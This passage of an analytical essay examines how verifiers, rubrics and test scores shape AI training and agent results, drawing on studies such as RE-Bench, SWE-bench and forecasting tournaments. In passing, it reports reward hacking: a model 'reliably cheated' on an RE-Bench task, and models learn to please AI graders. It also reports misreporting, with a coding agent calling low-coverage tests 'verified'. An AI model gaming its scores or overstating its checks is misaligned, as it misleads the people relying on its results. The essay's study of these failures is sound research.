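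Cheng and colleagues explain this with a model in which training changes which strategies an AI tends to use. This change carries over to tasks that resemble the training problems, but it helps only if the strategies favoured by training also work there. If this is right, τ would differ between fields and between starting models, and could be negative.

Training on tasks closer to creative work has had better results. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), reinforcement learning on word association improved story writing, creative problem solving and the understanding of humour and metaphor in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the tasks that needed a judge. However, the training also made the two smaller models' vocabulary less varied on one test.

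There is some direct evidence that models can learn research judgment from the unchecked steps in checkable projects. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes records of agents working on long tasks and finds points where the agent had to choose between two directions. The result the agent eventually recorded shows which direction was better, and a model has to choose without seeing that result. After training on such choices, a model chose better on unfamiliar tasks, and its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. This method works because the projects had outcomes to learn from, which a set of evaluation designs would not have.

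*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained to propose follow-up ideas with high potential impact, using feedback from the scientific community instead of project outcomes. A group of judges preferred its proposals to those of the untrained version. Finding out whether the ideas work would require doing the research.

### Substitutes for a scoring function

If transfer is incomplete, developers can try to build a verifier for each new field. The oldest method is the preference model. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a number, r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

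P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer pays for the comparisons once and can then use r to score millions of answers in training. But the model learns anything that tends to win comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that this includes length, formatting and the annotators' biases.

Gunjal and colleagues replace this overall impression with a rubric, which is a checklist for one particular question. A strong language model reads the question and a good reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question. A judge model checks each answer against the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

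reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The researchers used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. An answer that meets two essential criteria and an optional one but misses an important one gets 2.3 out of 3.0, or about 0.77. In a variant that did better overall, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one mark from 1 to 10. Training then continues as it would with test results.

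They tried this on medical advice, using Qwen2.5-7B and HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. When the judge gave marks from 1 to 10 without any help, the trained model scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Checklists written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and those written with one gave 35.9%, about the same as checklists written by people. Checklists therefore help, but so does information that the model in training lacks, which somebody has to supply.

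Some of this gain may be skill at satisfying checklists, since the researchers used checklists in both training and testing, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. But it can't all be that, because in a parallel experiment on science questions, training with checklists improved results on a multiple-choice exam by up to 7% compared with training on marks given without them.

How well checklist training works depends a lot on the quality of the checklists. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares two ways of producing checklists for training Qwen3-4B to write. The final WritingBench scores were 0.766 with the worse checklists and 0.863 with the better ones. Even without reinforcement learning, the model trained with the better checklists outscored the other model with it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which using answer keys for closed problems and checklists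 for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Developers can also train a model to check its own work. Liu and colleagues did this because their models did too little revising. A writer model produces a draft, and a judge model scores it and explains what is wrong. The writer then restates the criticism as its own thought and revises the draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score and trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of the resulting records. During later reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for criticising itself only if it found a real problem, proposed a suitable fix and carried it out.

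The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8, compared with 78.4 for reinforcement learning alone. Error correction can apparently work in writing, but the model needed specific training to use it. It learned to find only faults that the judge could already recognise.

Researchers can measure how much a substitute for a verifier loses only in a field that has a true verifier. Two of the copies that Yin and colleagues trained allow this comparison, because they practised on the same mathematics problems in the same order. An answer key graded one copy, and a preference model with no access to the key graded the other. The preference model produced 88% of the key's improvement on MATH-500 and 73% on AIME, but almost none on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the preference model produced 73% of the key's improvement on OlympiadBench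 and slightly more improvement than the key on AIME, so the individual figures are noisy.

The small loss is encouraging, but mathematics is probably a favourable case. A preference model can learn what sound mathematics looks like from huge amounts of text, and the people it imitates mostly agree on what is correct. Researchers can't make the same comparison for evaluation design or business strategy, which have no answer key and where people are less sure what is correct. Yin and colleagues also tested only single answers from small models, not long projects.

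Training with a judge stops helping once the judge can't tell a better answer from one that merely looks better. At that point J, which measures how well the verdicts separate good answers from bad, is zero or negative, and more training has no benefit or does harm. Better judges can raise this limit. Gunjal and colleagues found that checklists made judges of every size, especially small ones, agree more often with human preferences. But the model in training improves too. Zvi observes that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

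### Forecasting, where the answers come late

Forecasts can eventually be checked against an objective answer, but that may take months. In FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus, AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, then scores the teams against each other.

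The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest lead is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). The bots did not catch up steadily. They trailed by 11.3, 8.9 and 17.7 points in the three seasons before their worst result, in the second quarter of 2025. Individual people still took the top four places in summer 2026.

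Other comparisons have had similar results. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI likely matches people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that such questions are short-term and that the AI systems rely on market prices.

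One possible explanation for the bots' improvement is that developers don't have to wait for new answers. They can take a question whose answer is already known, show the model only material published before the outcome, and score its forecast at once. A common score is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. This turns slow feedback into fast feedback, and it works:

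- In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers used 100,000 past questions, most of them synthetic, and combined seven trained models to get a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than much larger frontier models.
- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27%, which put it ahead of a related model seven times its size.
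- Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model to search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On a variant of the Brier score, it got 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

Practice improved the small model enough to match an expensive one at low cost, but its 0.002 margin on 265 questions is too small to establish that it forecasts better.

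Past questions still provide a noisy training signal. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Suppose an event's true probability is 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 70% gets the better score, despite being further from the true probability. Over many such questions, the better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 Brier points, and it takes nearly 400 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that a model may have seen the answers in its pretraining data, in which case its score partly reflects memory.

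Learning from past questions probably explains only part of the bots' improvement. Hindustan Times attributes much of it to the general growth of language models. It also describes startups rerunning their bots on old questions to see which instructions and information would have produced better forecasts. Bot makers were already learning from old questions in 2025, when Metaculus listed manual review of a bot's past reasoning as a best practice. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, gathers material from several research services, gives it to general-purpose models and combines their forecasts, according to its maker.

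Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. The specialised systems also have other advantages, such as better research tools and paywalled data, so their use of past questions explains only part of that gap. General models might also have benefited from past questions, if AI companies included them in training.

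Speed may matter more than either kind of practice. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. If AI beats them at forecasting by doing that analysis, its success is weak evidence that its judgment has caught up with theirs. To separate the effects of speed and practice, someone could enter the same bot in a tournament twice, once with tuning on past questions and once without.

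AI forecasters seem weaker where past answers are scarce. One example is conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as an election result changing the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions. Long-range forecasts are even harder to practise because scoring them can take decades.

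Forecasts about AI have been poor, even though forecasters soon learn whether they were right. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The skill they had built from plenty of feedback on other subjects apparently didn't carry over to forecasting AI.

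Causal questions about real events may never be answered, because nobody can, for example, rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times, then compare the results with the AI's predictions.

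## How much does a score help while a system is working?

An AI system working on a task can improve an attempt by making one change at a time and keeping each change that raises the score. It can also make several complete attempts and submit the one that scores best.

Improving step by step can greatly reduce the number of tries an agent needs. Suppose a program needs ten improvements before it is fast enough, and each change the agent tries has a 1 in 20 chance of being the next improvement. With a timer, the agent can keep each improvement as it finds it, so it needs about 200 tries. Without a timer, it can't tell which changes to keep, and if it made ten untested changes per attempt, it would get all ten right about once in ten trillion attempts.

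Real agents can often work out in advance whether a change will help, so a score gives them a far smaller advantage than it would give an agent guessing blindly. That advantage should shrink as their predictions improve. It also depends on the score rising with each improvement. If a test fails until all ten changes are in place, the agent can't tell that it is getting closer.

### Choosing among finished attempts

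Best-of-k means making k attempts at a task and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 20% success rate and makes 10 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A perfect verifier finds a correct attempt whenever there is one, so the agent's success rate rises from 20% to about 89%. Without a verifier, the agent has to pick an attempt at random, and its success rate stays at 20%.

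Most verifiers reject some wrong answers but not all. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of those plus 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones. If the agent submits one of these 28 at random, it has a 71% chance of being right. With 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 200 right ones and 80 wrong ones, so the chance is still 71%. Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing attempt is right.

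In general, if the verifier accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, the ceiling is

ceiling = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the success rate after k attempts is this ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. For the agent with a 20% success rate, and verifiers that accept every right answer, the formula gives:

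| Attempts | No verifier | Accepts 50% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 31% | 45% | 49% |
| 10 | 20% | 33% | 69% | 89% |
| 100 | 20% | 33% | 71% | over 99.9% |

When an agent makes 10 attempts, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers provides about 70% of the gain from a perfect verifier, and one that accepts 50% provides about 20%. The ceiling on the success rate is much lower for hard tasks. If the agent succeeds on only 1% of attempts, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers can't raise its success rate above about 9%.

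The value of a score depends on how many attempts the agent can make. A perfect verifier adds 29 percentage points with three attempts and 69 with ten. As computing gets cheaper, agents can make more attempts, so the performance difference between tasks with and without a score could grow even if the models stay the same.

These figures exaggerate the gain because they are calculated as if all tasks were equally hard for the agent. An agent with an average success rate of 20% might solve a fifth of its tasks every time and the rest never, in which case ten attempts would be no better than one. In an example Iyengar gives, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. The simple formula predicts that ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of problems, but the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never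 solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Using different models has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same tasks. All 175 agent systems in a public collection of results failed on the same 26 of the 500 software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified.

### Experiments that remove or degrade the score

The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. The model solved 15.9% of them in one attempt. With 250 attempts and a perfect verifier to pick out a correct one, it solved 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The verifier was the same set of tests that graded the final result, so the experiment measures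 how much a perfect score helps, but an agent fixing a new bug wouldn't have those tests.

The researchers also gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct problems from MATH. The right answer was among its first 100 attempts for 82.9% of the problems, and among 10,000 attempts for 98.44%. The researchers then tried to pick the right answer without an answer key, either by taking the most common one or by using a trained model to score the attempts. From 100 to 10,000 attempts, the method that improved most went from solving 40.50% of the problems to 41.41%. With 10,000 attempts, the model had almost always produced the right answer, but these methods usually failed to select it.

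Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied good but imperfect verifiers. They had models repeatedly attempt short Python exercises until a program passed the exercise's standard tests, then checked whether that program was correct using a much larger set of tests. One exercise asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program passed the standard tests even though it turned decimals into whole numbers, because those tests included no decimals.

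They then counted each correct submission as +1 and each faulty submission that passed as −4. For all four models they plotted, the best policy was to stop after at most five attempts, even if attempts cost nothing. Models solve easy exercises early, so the programs that pass after many attempts are mostly for hard exercises, where a pass is more likely to be false. How soon an agent should stop depends on the penalty, which would be high for security software and low for a draft that someone will read anyway.

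Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that pass their tests, those from weaker models are more likely to be wrong. Iyengar found that the standard tests miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, accepting 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both can be true because stronger models make fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. If each writes 1,000 programs, about 14 of the weak model's 114 passing programs are wrong (12%), compared with 31 of the strong model's 931 (3%). A fixed set of tests therefore becomes less useful for finding a model's remaining errors as the model improves.

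Self-correction is a simple form of step-by-step improvement in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested it with and without an answer key. With the key, the researchers checked each answer and stopped as soon as the model was right. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The last column shows accuracy after two rounds of review.

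| Model and test | First answer | Review with answer key | Review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, questions needing several facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

Without the answer key, reviewing made the models' answers worse, because the models couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

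But the comparison overstates the value of feedback for reasoning. Accuracy can't fall if the model stops at its first right answer. On a multiple-choice test such as the one for common sense, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out an option, so even random guessing would improve. The GPT-4 results also come from only 200 mathematics questions and 100 of the questions that need several facts.

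These results are also partly out of date. As the previous section described, models trained on checkable problems now often verify their answers and backtrack as they reason about mathematics. Unlike GPT-4, they probably would not lose accuracy on school mathematics, though they seem to check their work much less on writing tasks.

Iyengar's 2026 analysis has newer evidence on imperfect verifiers, although it reuses public collections of attempts, mostly from older models. Eight language models judged answers to 500 problems from MATH, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Because the judges shared so many mistakes, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one barely changed the success rate (by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine verdicts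 added 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

Iyengar also studied a software agent with a second language model judging its attempts. When the agent made only one attempt, rejecting it if the judge rated it more likely wrong than right lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge also rejected good solutions. The judge helped a little when the agent made more attempts. Across budgets of 1 to 16 attempts, even the best level of strictness, chosen in hindsight, beat submitting a random attempt by only 3.6 points on average.

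### RE-Bench

Most of these experiments used short problems with one right answer. RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, is closer to real research. It contains seven tasks like those that engineers at AI companies do, such as writing scripts to train a model or making code run faster. Each task has a scoring function that gives credit for partial progress, and METR had human experts work on the same tasks for up to eight hours.

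According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the median expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, so most of the progress came after the first two hours. A score of about 1.22 beat 90% of the experts' attempts. The best AI result in early 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of roughly 0.6, which was close to the median expert's eight-hour score. However, Claude used best-of-k, and the comparison allowed models 16 hours per task.

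Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks for reasons that show the risks of selecting by score. On one, models could succeed by luck often enough that best-of-k would mostly pick lucky attempts. On the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and METR hadn't found a way to stop it.

As the first section described, agents ran the scoring function far more often than the experts did. Over eight hours, an agent would run it 200 to 300 times and an expert 27 times.

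Agents used the score heavily, but they may not have needed it. An agent writes code much faster than a person, so it has more versions to test each hour. An agent that could do nearly as well with three checks an hour might still make thirty if nothing discourages it. To measure how much agents depend on the score, someone would have to limit or remove the checks and see how much worse the results get.

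The kind of solution that agents found is better evidence. Professional forecasters who contributed to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast noted that a substantial part of the agents' performance came from tuning the starting solution's settings until they reached a local optimum, where no small change helps. Tuning depends on the score much more than a new idea does, because it is hard to predict whether a slightly different setting will be better. The experts also had a scoring function, but they improved more than fivefold between the second and eighth hours while checking it only about every 18 minutes.

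Scores have since risen sharply. For its time-horizon estimates, METR converts RE-Bench scores into passes and failures, using the human experts' average as the pass mark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles the results from METR's published records:

| Model | Share of runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

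The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3% pass rate and its average score of 0.6 probably comes partly from best-of-k and partly from the pass mark, which counts near misses as failures. Progress was also uneven between developers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25% of the time.

By early 2026, RE-Bench and most of METR's other tasks had become too easy to distinguish the best models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of the tasks in METR's time-horizon suite. RE-Bench could still help measure the effect of feedback if METR hid the scoring function from a strong model and used it only for grading afterwards, as it did with the tests in its software experiment. If Opus 4.6 still passed nearly every time, that would be good evidence that newer models can do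 this sort of research without a score.

### Searching for programs with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is probably the strongest example of what a score makes possible. Its user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a scoring function for candidate programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

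1. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new programs and runs the evaluator on them.
4. It adds the highest-scoring correct programs to the database and starts again.

The system also keeps a variety of programs, because if it kept only the best one, it could get stuck on an approach that can't be improved further. It does this, for example, by evolving several groups of programs separately or by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexity.

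In mathematics, the candidate is often a program that searches for an object, such as an arrangement of points, rather than the object itself. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evaluator gives each search program a fixed amount of time and scores it by the best object it finds. Each call to a language model, which takes a lot of compute, can then lead to many checks that each take little.

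*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve's uses, including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits in AI chips, training language models more efficiently and multiplying matrices. It also notes that the method covers only the parts of science that have evaluators.

These results don't measure how much feedback helps, because AlphaEvolve can't run without an evaluator. The nearest comparison would give the same language models the same amount of computing and ask for their single best program. The calculation with ten improvements suggests the difference could be very large on problems where progress comes in many small steps that are hard to predict.

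Writing the evaluator can be a substantial part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Many requirements became clear only after they saw what the system produced. For a new problem, experts therefore spend some of the time AlphaEvolve saves them on specifying what counts as a solution.

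### Can an agent write its own tests?

An agent without a score can make its own by writing tests based on its instructions and revising its code until they pass. If such tests were as good as the real ones, a lack of feedback would delay the agent only by the time it took to write them.

Kim points out that a test the agent derives from the problem and its solution can't add new information about whether the solution is correct, because correctness depends entirely on those two things. The test can still make existing information easier to use. Running a program is often much easier than working out what it will do, so a test can reveal a slip the agent would otherwise have missed. But if the agent has misunderstood the request, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

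Suppose an agent's tests catch all of its slips but none of its misunderstandings, and each kind of mistake accounts for half of its wrong attempts. The tests then accept 50% of wrong answers. In the earlier example, this limits the success rate to 33%, compared with 89% for ten attempts with a perfect verifier. The tests provide about a fifth of the improvement that a perfect verifier would. If misunderstandings accounted for only a tenth of the wrong attempts, the tests would provide about 70% of that improvement.

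The tests that agents write are often incomplete or wrong. *SCATE* (2026) describes how Gemini-CLI, Google's coding agent, wrote tests for part of a widely used Java library and reported that they were "generated and verified". But the tests exercised only 31% of the code's branches, the alternative paths a program can take. The paper argues that coding agents tend to test simple paths and avoid complicated logic. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) also found notable gaps in how well tests covered the code that agents submitted to software projects.

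A test can also check for the wrong behaviour. *REAgent* (2026) checked model-written tests against the original developers' fixes. A correct test for a bug should fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place. A significant share of the tests did not meet this standard, though more rounds of revision improved them. The researchers still found that imperfect tests could substantially improve an agent's results when the whole system was built around them.

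The most relevant experiment on recent models found little benefit from agents writing their own tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six leading models from late 2025 on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. How often a model wrote new test files had little relation to how many tasks it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them on 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and solved 71.8%, and Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

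The five models that regularly wrote these files put more print commands in them than pass-or-fail checks, so many of the files weren't really tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print commands and five checks per task. It mostly used the files to see what the code did, and then judged the output itself.

The researchers then changed the instructions for four of the models, asking two to write new test files and two not to.

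| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 466 of the 488 tasks where it had previously written none, and its output grew by 20%. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed before, but failed 27 that it had solved. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as much text per task when told not to write tests, so most of its testing effort may have been wasted.

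The two models that stopped writing tests both did slightly worse. Together, they lost 113 tasks and gained 91. That difference could well be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a real loss of up to about six percentage points for either model. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, and the models didn't always follow the instructions.

All the agents could still run the code and use the software projects' existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback barely matters. It measures what new test files add to that feedback, which may be little on well-tested projects. Self-written tests could matter more on a new project with no tests, though an agent would also have less information to work from when writing them.

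Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how much the models lost by not seeing the benchmark's hidden tests, so we can't calculate what share of that loss self-written tests recover. Measuring the loss would take a third set of runs, in which the same models could use the hidden tests while they worked. The loss would be the difference in results between those runs and the runs without new test files.

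## How much worse do AI systems do when tasks are messy or people judge the result?

Most real work is less tidy than a benchmark task. The goal may be vague, the situation may change during the work, and often only a person can judge the result. AI systems do worse under these conditions, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from missing feedback, because tasks without a score tend to be difficult in other ways too.

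### Messier tasks

METR looked for this effect among the software and research tasks it used to calculate its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, gives about 100 tasks a "messiness" score by counting how many of 16 features of real work each one has. These include limited resources, an unfamiliar situation, an environment that changes by itself, irreversible mistakes and a need to coordinate with others in real time. A few concern feedback directly, such as having no way to check a solution or no explicit description of how it will be scored.

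Even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average task had 3.2 of 16 messiness features, and none had more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the average success rate. A one-hour task with five features would therefore have a success rate about 24 points lower than a one-hour task with two. This trend can't continue in a straight line, because going from 3.2 features to 12, the middle of the range for a research paper, would lower the success rate by 71 points, and even the best models in the study completed only about half of the tasks. These data don't show how well models would do on work that messy.

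Kwa and colleagues also compared progress on the messier and tidier tasks, separately for tasks shorter and longer than an hour. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks but rose at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau. Forecasters later estimated delays of 15 and 7 months from this comparison. The newest model in the paper is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, so the comparison covers little of the period in which reinforcement learning on scored tasks became a standard stage of training. If that training has favoured tidy tasks, the gap in success rates could have widened since.

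The messiness score can't separate the effect of feedback from that of other factors, because a missing check counts the same as a need for coordination. One could compare tasks that differ only in whether the agent can check its work, but about 100 tasks would provide few close matches. METR also scored all of these tasks automatically, so the analysis doesn't cover work that only a person can judge.

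The failed runs give some hint of how feedback matters. The researchers read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4's most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed, which happened in 12 of its runs but only 2 of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early, a category that includes submitting a solution without checking whether it was correct. The two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable, since o1 failed on harder tasks. The researchers also had the impression that agents still struggled when there was no clear feedback loop or when they had to seek out information.

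### Knowing the project

The effects of missing context can be mistaken for the effects of missing feedback. Kwa and colleagues gave three models from 2024, including o1, six real tasks from one of METR's own software projects, without requiring that the tasks be automatically checkable. The project's maintainers scored each submission as they would a colleague's, from 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 if they could merge it (add it to the project) unchanged.

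The models did worse than METR's time-horizon results would predict from the maintainers' times, but about as well as those results would predict from the times of skilled contractors who didn't know the project. On the same work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the project well.

Although a person judged the results, the models did not do noticeably worse than on automatically scored tasks. Most of the apparent shortfall came from the choice of which person to time on the tasks. But with six tasks and three old models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of human grading.

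One of the tasks was to write simple comments in 10 Python files. It took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The models failed every one of about 30 runs. According to Kwa and colleagues, the models generally knew the tools and techniques better than the contractors but had trouble with the wider context of the project.

Human graders also vary in consistency. When two maintainers scored the same submissions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. Scores from a benchmark that hires outsiders to judge specialised work may therefore be quite noisy.

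### The same work under two graders

Judging the same finished work twice is a cleaner way to study grading. METR did this in August 2025 with the 18 software tasks described in the first section. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of mathematical and other functions, and three came from hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. Most tasks came with unusually thorough tests because METR had selected for tasks where the original developer had written some.

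The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a basic set of tools, passed all of the hidden tests in 38% of its runs (95% confidence interval of ±19 percentage points). That is roughly the rate expected from its one-hour time horizon, so these tasks weren't unusually hard as measured by the tests.

METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and decided whether a project could merge each one without substantial extra work. They rejected all 15, including the 4 that had passed the tests. The table gives the share of submissions with each kind of fault.

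| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Test results strongly predicted whether the code worked but barely predicted the other faults. Submissions that passed were about as likely to lack documentation or proper formatting as those that failed. Every submission had at least three of the five faults.

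Tests can miss unnecessary code, as one task shows. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting a symbol such as a family emoji, which a computer stores as several characters. The agent's version was about twice as long as the human developer's. It counts the symbols by adding one to the number of breaks between them, then checks whether the total is zero, which it never can be. The check has no effect, so no test will fail because of it, but anyone who maintains the code has to read it and work out why it is there.

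Most of these faults are easy to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original developers took to do such a task from scratch. By this measure, an agent that scores zero can still do about two thirds of the work, although someone also has to read its code. METR calls the repair times rough and subjective, because its researchers estimated them by comparing each submission with the human version and didn't make the repairs.

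The sample of 15 is small, and only four of those submissions passed the tests. If half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, four chosen at random would all be unfit about one time in 16. So the result is good evidence that many passing submissions need more work, but weak evidence that nearly all of them do.

The two projects are also demanding, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules for documentation and style. METR expects agents to do better where standards are looser, and thinks that better tools or a few good examples in the instructions might narrow the gap. An agent that can write documentation may still leave it out if nobody tells it how important it is to the project.

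METR chose these projects because they had been part of an earlier trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they could use AI. That result was hard to reconcile with a model that had a one-hour time horizon, since the trial included many one-hour tasks. The two findings are more compatible if a typical submission still needed half an hour of repairs.

A larger follow-up suggests that zero was too pessimistic. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

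The follow-up also measured how strict the maintainers were by having them review human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided the acceptance rates for AI by this figure, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Without the adjustment, rejections caused by picky or inconsistent reviewers would have counted against the models. The earlier study had no such comparison, so in some of its 15 rejections, the reviewers might also have rejected a human developer's first draft.

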